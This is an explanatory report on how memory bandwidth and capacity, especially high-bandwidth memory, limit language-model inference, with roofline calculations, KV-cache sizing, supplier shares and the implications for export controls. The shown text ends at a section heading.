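# Memory bandwidth and high-bandwidth memory controls as levers on AI inference capacity

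## How language models are served and what high-bandwidth memory does

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside a processor, so that data can move between the two far faster than with ordinary memory. Most advanced processors for artificial intelligence depend on HBM because large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, must read a great deal of stored data for every word they produce. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China, adding to its existing limits on the processors themselves.

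Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Following one request through a model is the easiest way to see what inference needs from the hardware.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 70B at 140 gigabytes when each weight takes 16 bits. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI processor from 2022, holds 80 gigabytes. The weights alone therefore don't fit on one H100, so the operator has to split even this mid-sized model across at least two chips or store the weights at lower precision.

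Suppose a user sends the model a document and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The system then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the model's layers in sequence, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes. Say the document and instruction total about 4,000 tokens and the summary will be 500.

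The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes all 4,000 tokens of the prompt in parallel, since they are all available from the start. In each layer, the model computes three further lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens. The closer the match, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. This lets a pronoun take its meaning from a name several pages earlier.

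The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the serving software keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens, or about a third of a megabyte per token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of about 500 kilobytes per token for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, which adds up to tens of gigabytes for a long input.

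Prefill ends with the first token of the summary. The model generates the other 499 one at a time in the second phase, decode. In each step, it runs the newest token through all the layers, compares it with everything in the cache, adds one key and value per layer to the cache, and produces the next token. The steps cannot run in parallel because each one takes the previous one's output as its input.

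Decode involves little arithmetic per step but a lot of reading. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a primer on HBM from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that the processor reads both the weights and the entire KV cache again for every new token. In the example that means about 141 gigabytes of data for one token of perhaps four letters, and some 70 terabytes for the whole summary. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, read less per step, though all of their weights still have to sit in memory.)

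The cache can also save work when the user asks a follow-up question. A system that has kept it needs to run prefill only on the new tokens, a step that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill. AI agents benefit greatly from this because they call tools over many rounds, provided there is somewhere to store the cache between rounds.

### Many requests at once

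Reading 140 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user would be very wasteful, so operators use batching, which means processing many users' sequences together in one step. The number of sequences is the batch size. With 20 users whose requests all look like the one above, a decode step reads the weights once and each of the 20 caches once, about 166 gigabytes in total, and produces 20 tokens. Memory traffic falls from 141 gigabytes per token to a little over 8. The saving comes entirely from the weights, which all users share. Each conversation has its own cache, so cache traffic grows with every user added.

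Requests arrive at different times and produce answers of different lengths. If the operator assembles a batch and runs it to the end, the batch shrinks as the short answers finish, and so do the savings from batching. Serving software therefore uses continuous batching, which adds a new request as soon as there is space. Han, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* how this causes delays. When a long prompt enters the batch, its prefill takes much longer than a decode step, and every other request has to wait for its next token. Splitting the prompt into chunks helps only partly, because small chunks delay the new request's first token and large ones still hold up the other requests.

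Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines and send the KV cache between them over a fast network. Han and colleagues point out that this leaves much of the prefill machines' memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that can move between memory and processor) idle, along with most of the decode machines' arithmetic capacity. But an operator who separates the phases can buy a different kind of chip for each, so a shortage of fast memory need not affect both equally.

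A larger batch raises total output but usually makes each user wait longer for the next token, so a system can produce many tokens per second in total and still be too slow for anyone to want to use. Inference capacity here therefore means the number of tokens per second that a stock of hardware can serve at an acceptable speed for each user. The acceptable speed depends on the work. A person reading along needs a modest, steady pace, an agent working through thousands of steps benefits from a much faster one, and speed matters little for an overnight job.

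### Inside an accelerator

This work runs on accelerators, which are packaged chips for AI. Most are descended from graphics processing units (GPUs) and are still called GPUs. Each package contains several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies in the middle perform the arithmetic. A logic die has some very fast memory of its own, but far too little for the weights of a large model, so the HBM stacks along its edges hold the weights and the KV cache. The interposer, a thin layer underneath that is often made of silicon, has fine wiring that connects the stacks to the logic die.

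Each stack usually has eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the same basic technology as a computer's main memory, on top of a base die that handles the traffic with the processor. Copper-filled channels called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies and carry data between them. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that these channels can occupy the whole face of a die, which leaves room for many more connections than between side-by-side dies, which can exchange data only across their edges.

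*RoMe* (2025), a paper on memory design for language models, describes the path of a single read. One small section of a DRAM die delivers 256 bits, which cross the die to the vias, travel down to the base die, and continue over the interposer to the logic die. Meanwhile, other sections on the same layer and on other layers do the same through their own channels, of which the newest generation has 32 per stack. Each layer connects to only some of the stack's data lines, but together the layers keep all of them busy.

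HBM's bandwidth advantage comes almost entirely from the number of those lines. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a module of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary server memory, with both running at 6.4 gigabits per second on each line. The stack moves 1,638 gigabytes per second and the module 51, a factor of 32 that matches the ratio of their data lines, 2,048 to 64. The stack also uses about a tenth as much energy for each byte it moves. HBM responds to an individual request no sooner than DDR5 does (both take between 10 and 100 nanoseconds), and the module in this comparison holds more data, 64 gigabytes against the stack's 48.

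Patel and colleagues count over a thousand wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary chip package can hold wiring that dense, so the wires run through an interposer. They also have to be short, to save time and energy, so each stack must sit right next to the logic die. Usually two of the die's four edges serve the memory and the other two carry connections to the outside. This leaves little space for memory beside the die, so manufacturers stack memory chips vertically to fit enough in.

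### Six-fold growth in ten years, and three suppliers

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, list the highest speed and capacity of each generation of HBM. The bandwidth of a stack is the product of the two columns before it, the speed of one line and the number of lines, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes.

| Generation | Year | Speed per line (gigabits/s) | Data lines | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (gibibytes) | NVIDIA accelerator and its number of stacks |
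|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100, 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 1,024 | 461 | 24 | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 | 24 | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 48 | B100, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 | R100, 8 |

Up to HBM3E, all of the gain in bandwidth per stack came from faster signalling over the same 1,024 lines. HBM4 doubled the number of lines, and its nominal speed per line is slightly lower than HBM3E's. Accelerators also carry more stacks than they used to, so bandwidth per package has grown faster than bandwidth per stack.

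Actual products can fall above or below these figures. NVIDIA specifies 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the faster version of the H100, or 670 gigabytes per second for each of its five stacks, well under the maximum for HBM3. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specified up to 8 gigabits per second per line for HBM4 in April 2025, but Samsung (2026) began shipping faster stacks in February 2026. These run at 11.7 gigabits per second per line and can reach 13, for a maximum of 3.3 terabytes per second per stack. They held 24 to 36 gigabytes, with 48 to follow, still well short of the 64 in the table. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and 19.2 terabytes per second, which is 3.6 times the memory and 5.7 times the bandwidth of an H100.

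These stacks are hard to make. The vias take up space that could otherwise store data. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, fits 85% more bits into a square millimetre of its older DDR4 memory than into its HBM3. Each added layer also makes a stack more likely to fail. If 99% of the bonds between layers succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks come out intact. A factory that already makes ordinary DRAM can convert to HBM, but it needs additional tools to etch and fill the vias, and those tools are the main bottleneck. Ordinary memory became much cheaper between 2022 and 2025, but Ma and Patterson find that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023.

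Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that in October the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter, but Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026) reports that Samsung told investors it expected HBM4 to make up more than 60% of its own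 HBM revenue in the second half of the year.

For export controls, the ranking matters less than the small number of suppliers and how the chips are assembled. Memory makers produce the stacks separately from the logic dies, and a packaging plant joins the two later. A government can therefore block the sale of stacks even to a country that makes its own logic dies, as the US rule of December 2024 did to China. According to AI Frontiers, HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

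Inference capacity matters to policy because a company or government that has a model's weights still needs many accelerators to run the model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once. The weights are a file, which it may have produced by training the model, downloaded from a developer that publishes its weights, or stolen. Export controls can restrict the accelerators' arithmetic performance, the memory that supplies them with data, or both. Does restricting memory limit inference capacity more effectively than restricting arithmetic?

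## Why generating tokens is limited by memory bandwidth

A restriction on memory limits inference more than one on arithmetic only if memory is what a chip runs short of first. The usual way to find out is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) introduced in *Roofline*, a paper on multicore processors that predates today's chatbots by more than a decade. Any piece of computing work needs some number of bytes from memory and some number of arithmetic operations. A chip can fetch the next data while it works on the last, so the two jobs overlap and the slower one determines how long the work takes:

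*time = the longer of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate)*

Real chips don't overlap the two jobs perfectly. If a chip did one after the other, the total would be the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the longer one (*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*). The formula also leaves out overheads such as the time to start each operation. It gives the best speed a chip could reach, and actual speeds are lower, sometimes by a lot.

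Engineers compare the two times using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a piece of work involves for each byte it reads from memory. Every chip has a threshold intensity, equal to its arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Work below the threshold is memory-bound, so the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, and the attainable speed rises with intensity. Above the threshold, the attainable speed is flat because the work is compute-bound, and faster memory wouldn't help.

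*What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer by the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives two examples that show how far apart intensities can be. With 16-bit numbers, multiplying a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers by a single column of 4,096 numbers takes about one operation per byte. Multiplying the same table by another table that size takes 1,365 operations per byte, because the chip reuses each number many times after reading it. Decode for a single user consists mostly of the first kind of multiplication, and prefill mostly of the second.

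### A 70-billion-weight model on one H100

If each weight is stored in one byte (8 bits), a model with 70 billion weights fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second. Its 8-bit arithmetic rate is about 1,979 trillion operations per second for ordinary matrices. NVIDIA lists twice that rate, 3,958 trillion, but that figure applies only to matrices with zeros in a certain regular pattern.

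To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all the weights:

*70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 20.9 milliseconds*

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the token needs about 140 billion operations:

*140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second = 0.07 milliseconds*

The step therefore takes about 21 milliseconds, and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic units are busy for about 0.3% of that time. Doubling the chip's arithmetic rate would not speed up generation, and cutting it by 90% would not noticeably slow it, but halving the memory bandwidth would halve the speed.

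This leaves out the KV cache, which makes little difference in a short conversation with a single user. At 4,000 tokens, the 1.3-gigabyte cache adds about 0.4 milliseconds.

### Spreading the weights over many users

All users in a batch share one reading of the weights, so the reading time stays at 20.9 milliseconds while the arithmetic time grows by 0.07 milliseconds per user. The two times are equal at a batch size of about 295.

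| Users in the batch | Reading the weights (ms) | Arithmetic with the weights (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0.07 | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 48 | 1,530 |
| 295 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 48 | 14,100 |
| 590 | 20.9 | 41.7 | 24 | 14,100 |

If we ignore the caches, up to 295 users can share the chip without slowing each other down. Beyond that, total throughput stops growing and each new user slows the others.

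The threshold works out the same way for any model whose weights all take part in every token:

*batch size = arithmetic rate × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)*

The threshold batch size doesn't depend on the number of weights, since a larger model takes proportionally longer both to read and to compute. Precision often makes no difference either. With 16-bit weights and arithmetic, the chip reads twice as many bytes as with 8-bit but performs half as many operations per second, so the threshold is still 295. The threshold falls when operators store the weights at a lower precision than they compute in. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 needs a batch of only about 148.

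Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. In a large batch, different tokens need different weights, so the chip reads nearly all 46.7 billion while doing the arithmetic for only 12.9 billion per token. That raises the threshold by a factor of 3.6, to about 1,070 users. A big provider can find that many users. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes, considers a batch of about 2,000 on a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which would produce about 128,000 tokens per second, and estimates that this is about a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini.

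If weights were all that a chip had to read, then, a busy provider could make arithmetic the limit just by filling its batches.

### Why attention doesn't benefit from a larger batch

Reading the KV cache brings no such saving, since each user has their own. (Users whose prompts begin with the same text can share that part of the cache, but the rest is private.)

The model's design determines the intensity of attention. Llama 3 70B runs attention in 64 parallel copies per layer, called query heads, and each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. The chip therefore uses each number in the cache eight times per step, with one multiplication and one addition each time. That is 16 operations per 16-bit number, or 8 per byte. The H100's threshold for 16-bit arithmetic is 295 operations per byte, so attention can use less than 3% of the chip's arithmetic rate.

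A second user adds a second cache, which doubles both the operations and the bytes, so the ratio of operations to bytes stays at 8. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Tejinder Singh, 2026) shows that batch size cancels out of the formula in the general case. An exercise in *How To Scale Your Model* shows the same effect with weights. If each member of a batch had its own weight matrix, the ratio at 8 bits would stay at about 2, however large the batch.

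On the H100 in the example, each additional user with 4,000 tokens of context adds about 0.39 milliseconds of reading but only 0.08 milliseconds of arithmetic, including the arithmetic for attention. Reading takes longer from the start because of the weights, and it also grows almost five times as fast, so it always takes longer than the arithmetic. Arithmetic time can exceed reading time only with very short contexts. Each user adds the same amount of time for both at a context of about 740 tokens, or a page or two of text. For the same model with 16-bit weights, whose arithmetic takes twice as long, Singh's formula puts this point at about 1,400 tokens. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), which analyses a different kind of model on two GPUs, puts it at only about 200. With longer contexts, *WaveFront Decoding* finds that the intensity levels off at between 1/22 and 1/5 of what those GPUs would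 need, whatever the batch size.

These comparisons treat the step as a whole, but within each layer the chip multiplies by the weights and performs attention in turn, and the two parts can have different limits. In a batch of 600 users, weight multiplication would be limited by compute while attention would still be limited by memory bandwidth. A faster arithmetic unit would therefore shorten the step somewhat, but would do little to speed up attention, which takes up the larger part of the step.

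Batching therefore shifts memory traffic from the weights to the caches. Singh calculates that a 16-bit Llama 3 70B serving a single user reads more cache than weights once the context exceeds 427,000 tokens, which is longer than most books. The threshold falls to 13,400 tokens per user for a batch of 32 and to 1,700 for a batch of 256. Agents working through a large codebase easily exceed both of these lower thresholds. At 128,000 tokens of context per user, increasing the batch beyond eight users raises the intensity of the whole step from 8 operations per byte to at most 11.3.

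On a real chip, the batch usually stops growing because the memory has no room for more caches. The memory's capacity also limits how long reading can take. An H100 with full memory needs 80 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second, or 24 milliseconds, to read all of it once. The same division gives 15 milliseconds for Rubin, and according to *Entries for July 14, 2026*, the figure has stayed around 20 milliseconds through many generations of HBM.

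The resulting trade-off is clearest with small models because they leave more of the memory free. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a lone user of an H100 could get a token about every 5 milliseconds. As caches fill the other 64 gigabytes, the interval rises towards 24 milliseconds. imec has modelled the same trade-off for this version of Llama 3 on an H100 with more memory. At first, adding users raises total output quickly and slows each user only slightly. Later, when reading the caches takes up most of each step, adding users barely raises total output and slows everyone sharply. Operators want to stay in the first range, and more bandwidth widens it.

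### Doing more with each byte

The figure of 8 operations per byte applies to one design of attention. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses another, called multi-head latent attention. It stores a single compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer, and all 128 query heads work from that list, so the chip performs far more operations on each number it reads. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, calculate an intensity of about 242 operations per byte for this design, compared with 16 if the same model used eight groups of heads, each with its own keys and values. The higher figure is close to the threshold of 295 for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same arithmetic rate and bandwidth.

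Some models propose more than one token at a time, which lets the system check two tokens for the same user in one step. Both tokens use the same cache, so one read serves both and the intensity doubles to 484. This is past the threshold, so arithmetic becomes the limit, and Meng and Pan expect the chip to process only 1.22 times as many tokens per second.

The intensity of 242 applies when one GPU handles all the heads. If the operator divides the heads among eight GPUs, each needs a full copy of the compressed cache but does only an eighth of the work with it, so the intensity drops to about 30. Checking several tokens at once also doesn't guarantee that decoding will leave the memory-bound range. In *WaveFront Decoding*, decoding remained memory-bound at the small batch sizes considered, even with a shared cache.

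The best design also depends on the chip. NVIDIA's H20-3e has more bandwidth than the H800, at 4.8 terabytes per second, but it can do only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its threshold is 31 operations per byte. On a single H20-3e, DeepSeek's attention is heavily compute-bound. Meng and Pan modified a 671-billion-weight DeepSeek model to also run in the grouped form, which needs less arithmetic and is easier to divide among GPUs. On eight H20-3e chips, this form produced 22% to 35% more tokens per second at equal batch sizes. The modified model kept its average accuracy on eight standard tests but became noticeably worse at predicting text. A developer who knows which chips will run a model can thus reduce arithmetic by accepting more memory traffic, or the reverse.

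Storing the cache at lower precision is a simpler way to save bandwidth, but memory bandwidth still limits decode. Singh puts Llama 3 70B's attention at 64 operations per byte even when the cache uses 2 bits per number, and the H100's threshold is 4.6 times higher. Lower precision helps more when the cache accounts for more of the memory traffic. With 128,000 tokens of context, shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size would speed up decode by a factor of 1.25 for one user and 4.8 for a batch of 32. These speedups are calculated upper limits, and compression this strong can make the model's answers worse.

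### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

The threshold is high because chip designers have found it easier to add arithmetic than bandwidth, a problem known as the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing.

The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but language models don't need. 16-bit arithmetic is a better comparison for AI, so the table below uses it. The last column gives the operations per byte at which a chip changes from memory-bound to compute-bound. At 16 bits, this number is also the batch size at which reading the weights stops being the limit.

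| Accelerator | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Threshold (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 153 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 5.3 | 247 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

The threshold roughly doubled between the V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022 but hasn't risen since. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic rate and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so its threshold at this precision is about the same. Ma and Patterson's prediction hasn't come true so far. Chipmakers have kept bandwidth growing in step with arithmetic by putting more and faster HBM on each package. A country that can't buy those stacks could still improve its logic dies, but most of the extra arithmetic capacity would go unused during decode.

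Moving data also takes energy. Patel and Singh cite estimates that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on them. The estimates are for an old manufacturing process and for ordinary memory, which is less efficient than HBM, but they help explain why adding bandwidth takes a lot of power.

### Measured speeds fall short of the limit

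All of this assumes that a chip reads from memory at its full rated speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, May 2026) tested that assumption for the simplest case, a single user. Chen was interested in robots and cars that run their own models, which normally serve one user at a time.

Chen tested three models, each with 7 to 8 billion 16-bit weights, on four NVIDIA GPUs at four context lengths between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. The models ran on rented cloud machines in PyTorch, a common programming library, without the specialised serving software that large providers use. For each combination, Chen ran five warm-up steps, timed another 30 and took the median. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the smallest GPU, which left 44. Chen then compared each median with the minimum time from the roofline formula, which divides the bytes of weights and cache by the peak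 bandwidth.

These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context:

| GPU | Peak bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | Minimum time per token (ms) | Measured time per token (ms) | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 has HBM and the L40S has ordinary graphics memory with less than half the bandwidth, yet they produced tokens at practically the same speed. The other two models showed a similar pattern. The H100 never exceeded 31% of its peak in any of its 12 combinations.

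Chen's explanation is that the GPU has to wait for instructions. Each step of this model runs roughly 280 small operations, which the server's main processor launches one by one. Each launch takes about the same time on any GPU. The L4 reads memory so slowly that the next operation is ready before the current one finishes, while the H100 finishes early and sits idle until the next launch.

To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of operations once and replays it with a single command. If launching was the problem, this should help the H100 a lot and the L4 hardly at all. Chen decided beforehand that a speed-up of less than about 15% on the H100, or more than that on the L4, would count against the explanation. Over ten fresh sessions, the H100's average time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a speed-up of 26%, compared with 3% on the L4.

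Launch overhead does slow down the H100, but it explains only part of the gap between the measured time and the theoretical minimum. The gap was about 10 milliseconds, and CUDA Graphs saved 3. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 used less than 40% of its peak bandwidth. Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is what limits the H100 in this test goes further than the experiment supports, because most of the gap is still unexplained.

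Software also determined how much the L4 gained from smaller weights. Cutting them from 16 bits to about 4 should make decode nearly four times as fast on a memory-bound chip. Chen tried three programs. One reduced the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 59, another to 45, and the third, which its developers had tuned for this type of GPU, to 17. The chip and model were the same each time, and the difference came from how efficiently each program handled the compressed weights.

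Large providers use better software than Chen's basic setup, and they batch requests. Still, Finn reports in *Inference Arithmetic* that, in public benchmarks on several accelerators, real systems running Llama 70B reach only 20% to 50% of their theoretical peak throughput. Finn, whose company sells inference, attributes this to software overhead, scheduling and imperfect communication between GPUs. The formula can even rank results incorrectly. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method that reads only part of the cache at each step, and compares the measured gains with those that bandwidth alone would predict. Of the three models it covers, the one with the smallest predicted gain had the largest measured gain.

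Peak bandwidth sets an upper limit on decode speed, and a chip's actual speed can be far below it. Cutting off a country's access to HBM may therefore slow its inference less than the specifications suggest, at least for small models with one user at a time, where the L40S kept up with the A100. Better software could also speed up a chip that uses only a third of its bandwidth, and export controls on memory can't prevent that.

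Serving many users is harder without HBM. When Chen raised the batch from one user to four, the H100 produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second. The L4 couldn't run the larger batch because its 24 gigabytes of memory weren't enough.

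## How memory capacity limits the number of users and the length of context

Every conversation in progress, or session, needs its own KV cache, and all the caches have to fit in memory beside the weights. The model's design determines how large each one is:

*cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. The key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so every token adds 163,840 numbers to the cache. That takes 328 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, or 164 kilobytes at 8 bits.

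The number of sessions that fit at once follows directly:

*sessions = (memory − weights) ÷ cache per session*

Singh calculates this for single chips. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3, stored at 16 bits per weight, leaves room on an H100 for 488,000 tokens of cache. One user could fill that with a very long document, or 59 users could have 8,192 tokens each. The 70-billion-weight version needs a larger chip. On a B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, it leaves room for 159,000 tokens.

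### Eight H100s and a 70-billion-weight model

A common server has eight H100s, with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory and 26.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Suppose it runs the 70-billion-weight model with weights and cache at 8 bits, and every session has 8,192 tokens of context.

*cache per session: 163,840 bytes × 8,192 = 1.34 gigabytes*

*sessions: (640 − 70) ÷ 1.34 = about 424*

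*time per step: 640 gigabytes ÷ 26.8 terabytes per second = about 24 milliseconds*

*output: 424 tokens ÷ 24 milliseconds = about 17,750 tokens per second*

Each user gets about 42 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The eight chips do the arithmetic for 424 tokens in about 4 milliseconds, so their arithmetic units are idle for more than 80% of each step.

Longer contexts leave room for fewer sessions:

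| Context per session (tokens) | Cache per session (GB) | Sessions that fit | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.34 | 1,698 | 71,100 |
| 8,192 | 1.34 | 424 | 17,750 |
| 32,768 | 5.4 | 106 | 4,440 |
| 131,072 | 21.5 | 26 | 1,110 |
| 1,048,576 | 172 | 3 | 137 |

Each user's speed hardly changes from row to row, because the chips read a nearly full memory at every step. Total output is inversely proportional to context length. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulations of the same Llama model on eight hypothetical chips with slightly more memory and bandwidth than H100s. Output fell from 48,000 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context to 1,500 at 128,000.

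Memory capacity affects the server's total output much less than bandwidth does. With twice the memory but the same bandwidth, the server could hold 901 sessions, but each step would take twice as long. Each user would get 21 tokens per second, and total output would rise by only 6%. With half the memory, it would hold 186 sessions at 84 tokens per second each, and total output would fall by 12%. Halving the bandwidth instead would halve total output.

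The speed users need determines whether memory capacity is the limit. If they need 100 tokens per second, each step can take at most 10 milliseconds, in which time the server can read 268 gigabytes. The server could then run 147 sessions, with more than half of its memory unused. Extra capacity helps when users accept less than about 42 tokens per second, as in overnight jobs, or when a model or a single long session would otherwise not fit.

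These figures are upper limits because serving software also needs memory for intermediate results. In a test on one H100, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) allotted 85% of the memory to weights and cache. With Alibaba's 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B, this left room for 245,088 tokens of cache, enough for 119 sessions of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768. The same 85% limit would cut the eight-chip server's capacity from 424 sessions to 353.

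Older software reserved space for the longest answer each request might produce, which wasted 60% to 80% of the cache memory, according to measurements Singh cites. Current software uses a technique called paging, which allocates memory in small blocks, typically 16 tokens each, as a session grows. Paging wastes less than 4% of the memory and doesn't affect the model's answers.

When the cache is full, new requests have to wait, or the software interrupts sessions that are already running. In a test with 256 sequences submitted together, *FluxMoE* (2026) found that raising the cache space from 20 to 60 gigabytes increased the average number of sequences running at once by 36% and total output by 70%. The extra space made no difference for smaller batches that already fitted.

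### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add weights without adding much arithmetic. The memory still has to hold every expert, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, is an extreme case. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, choosing 16 of 896 experts (*Kimi K3*, 2026). It has 40 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B but does only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen H100s could just hold the weights, with almost no memory left for users' caches.

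Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FengHuang*, describe this as a general trend. They find that arithmetic per token has stayed roughly level or fallen since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, while memory needs have kept growing. They also find that NVIDIA's GB200 has 34 times as much arithmetic capacity per gigabyte of memory as the V100. Much of that increase probably comes from measuring newer chips at lower precision. With both measured at 16 bits, the ratio rises only about threefold from a 32-gigabyte V100 to a B200. Even so, chips have gained more arithmetic capacity than mixture-of-experts models need, and too little memory.

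### Reasoning and long contexts

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Ma and Patterson list this among the trends that strain memory, since every token in the chain goes into the cache. If a user asks the example model a 1,000-token question and it writes 31,000 tokens before finishing, the session's cache grows from 0.16 to 5.2 gigabytes, even though the user may see only a short answer.

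Agents add to their context with every file they open and every tool they call. Davies and colleagues calculate that one user's cache at 64,000 tokens takes about 16 gigabytes on Llama 3.1 405B. With 32 such users, a server needs at least 881 gigabytes for weights and caches, which exceeds the combined memory of eight H100s.

### Storing numbers at lower precision

The simplest way to save memory is quantisation, which means storing each number in fewer bits. The example server stores its cache at 8 bits and holds 424 sessions. It would hold 212 at 16 bits and 849 at 4 bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits would also double total output, because the chips would read half as many bytes for each session.

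Quality drops only slightly down to about 4 bits, but below that it drops quickly with crude methods. A few positions in the keys have much larger values than the rest, so rounding everything on the same scale loses the smaller values. Better methods scale each position separately and store the outliers at full precision. One method that Singh reviews predicts text almost as well at 3 bits, and has modest losses at 2 bits that depend on the task.

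Developers now also train their models to work with low precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing most of the cache at 8 bits and the expert weights at 4. In its next model, DeepSeek lowered most of the cache to 4 bits too, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports only a marginal drop in performance. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

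### Sharing and compressing keys and values

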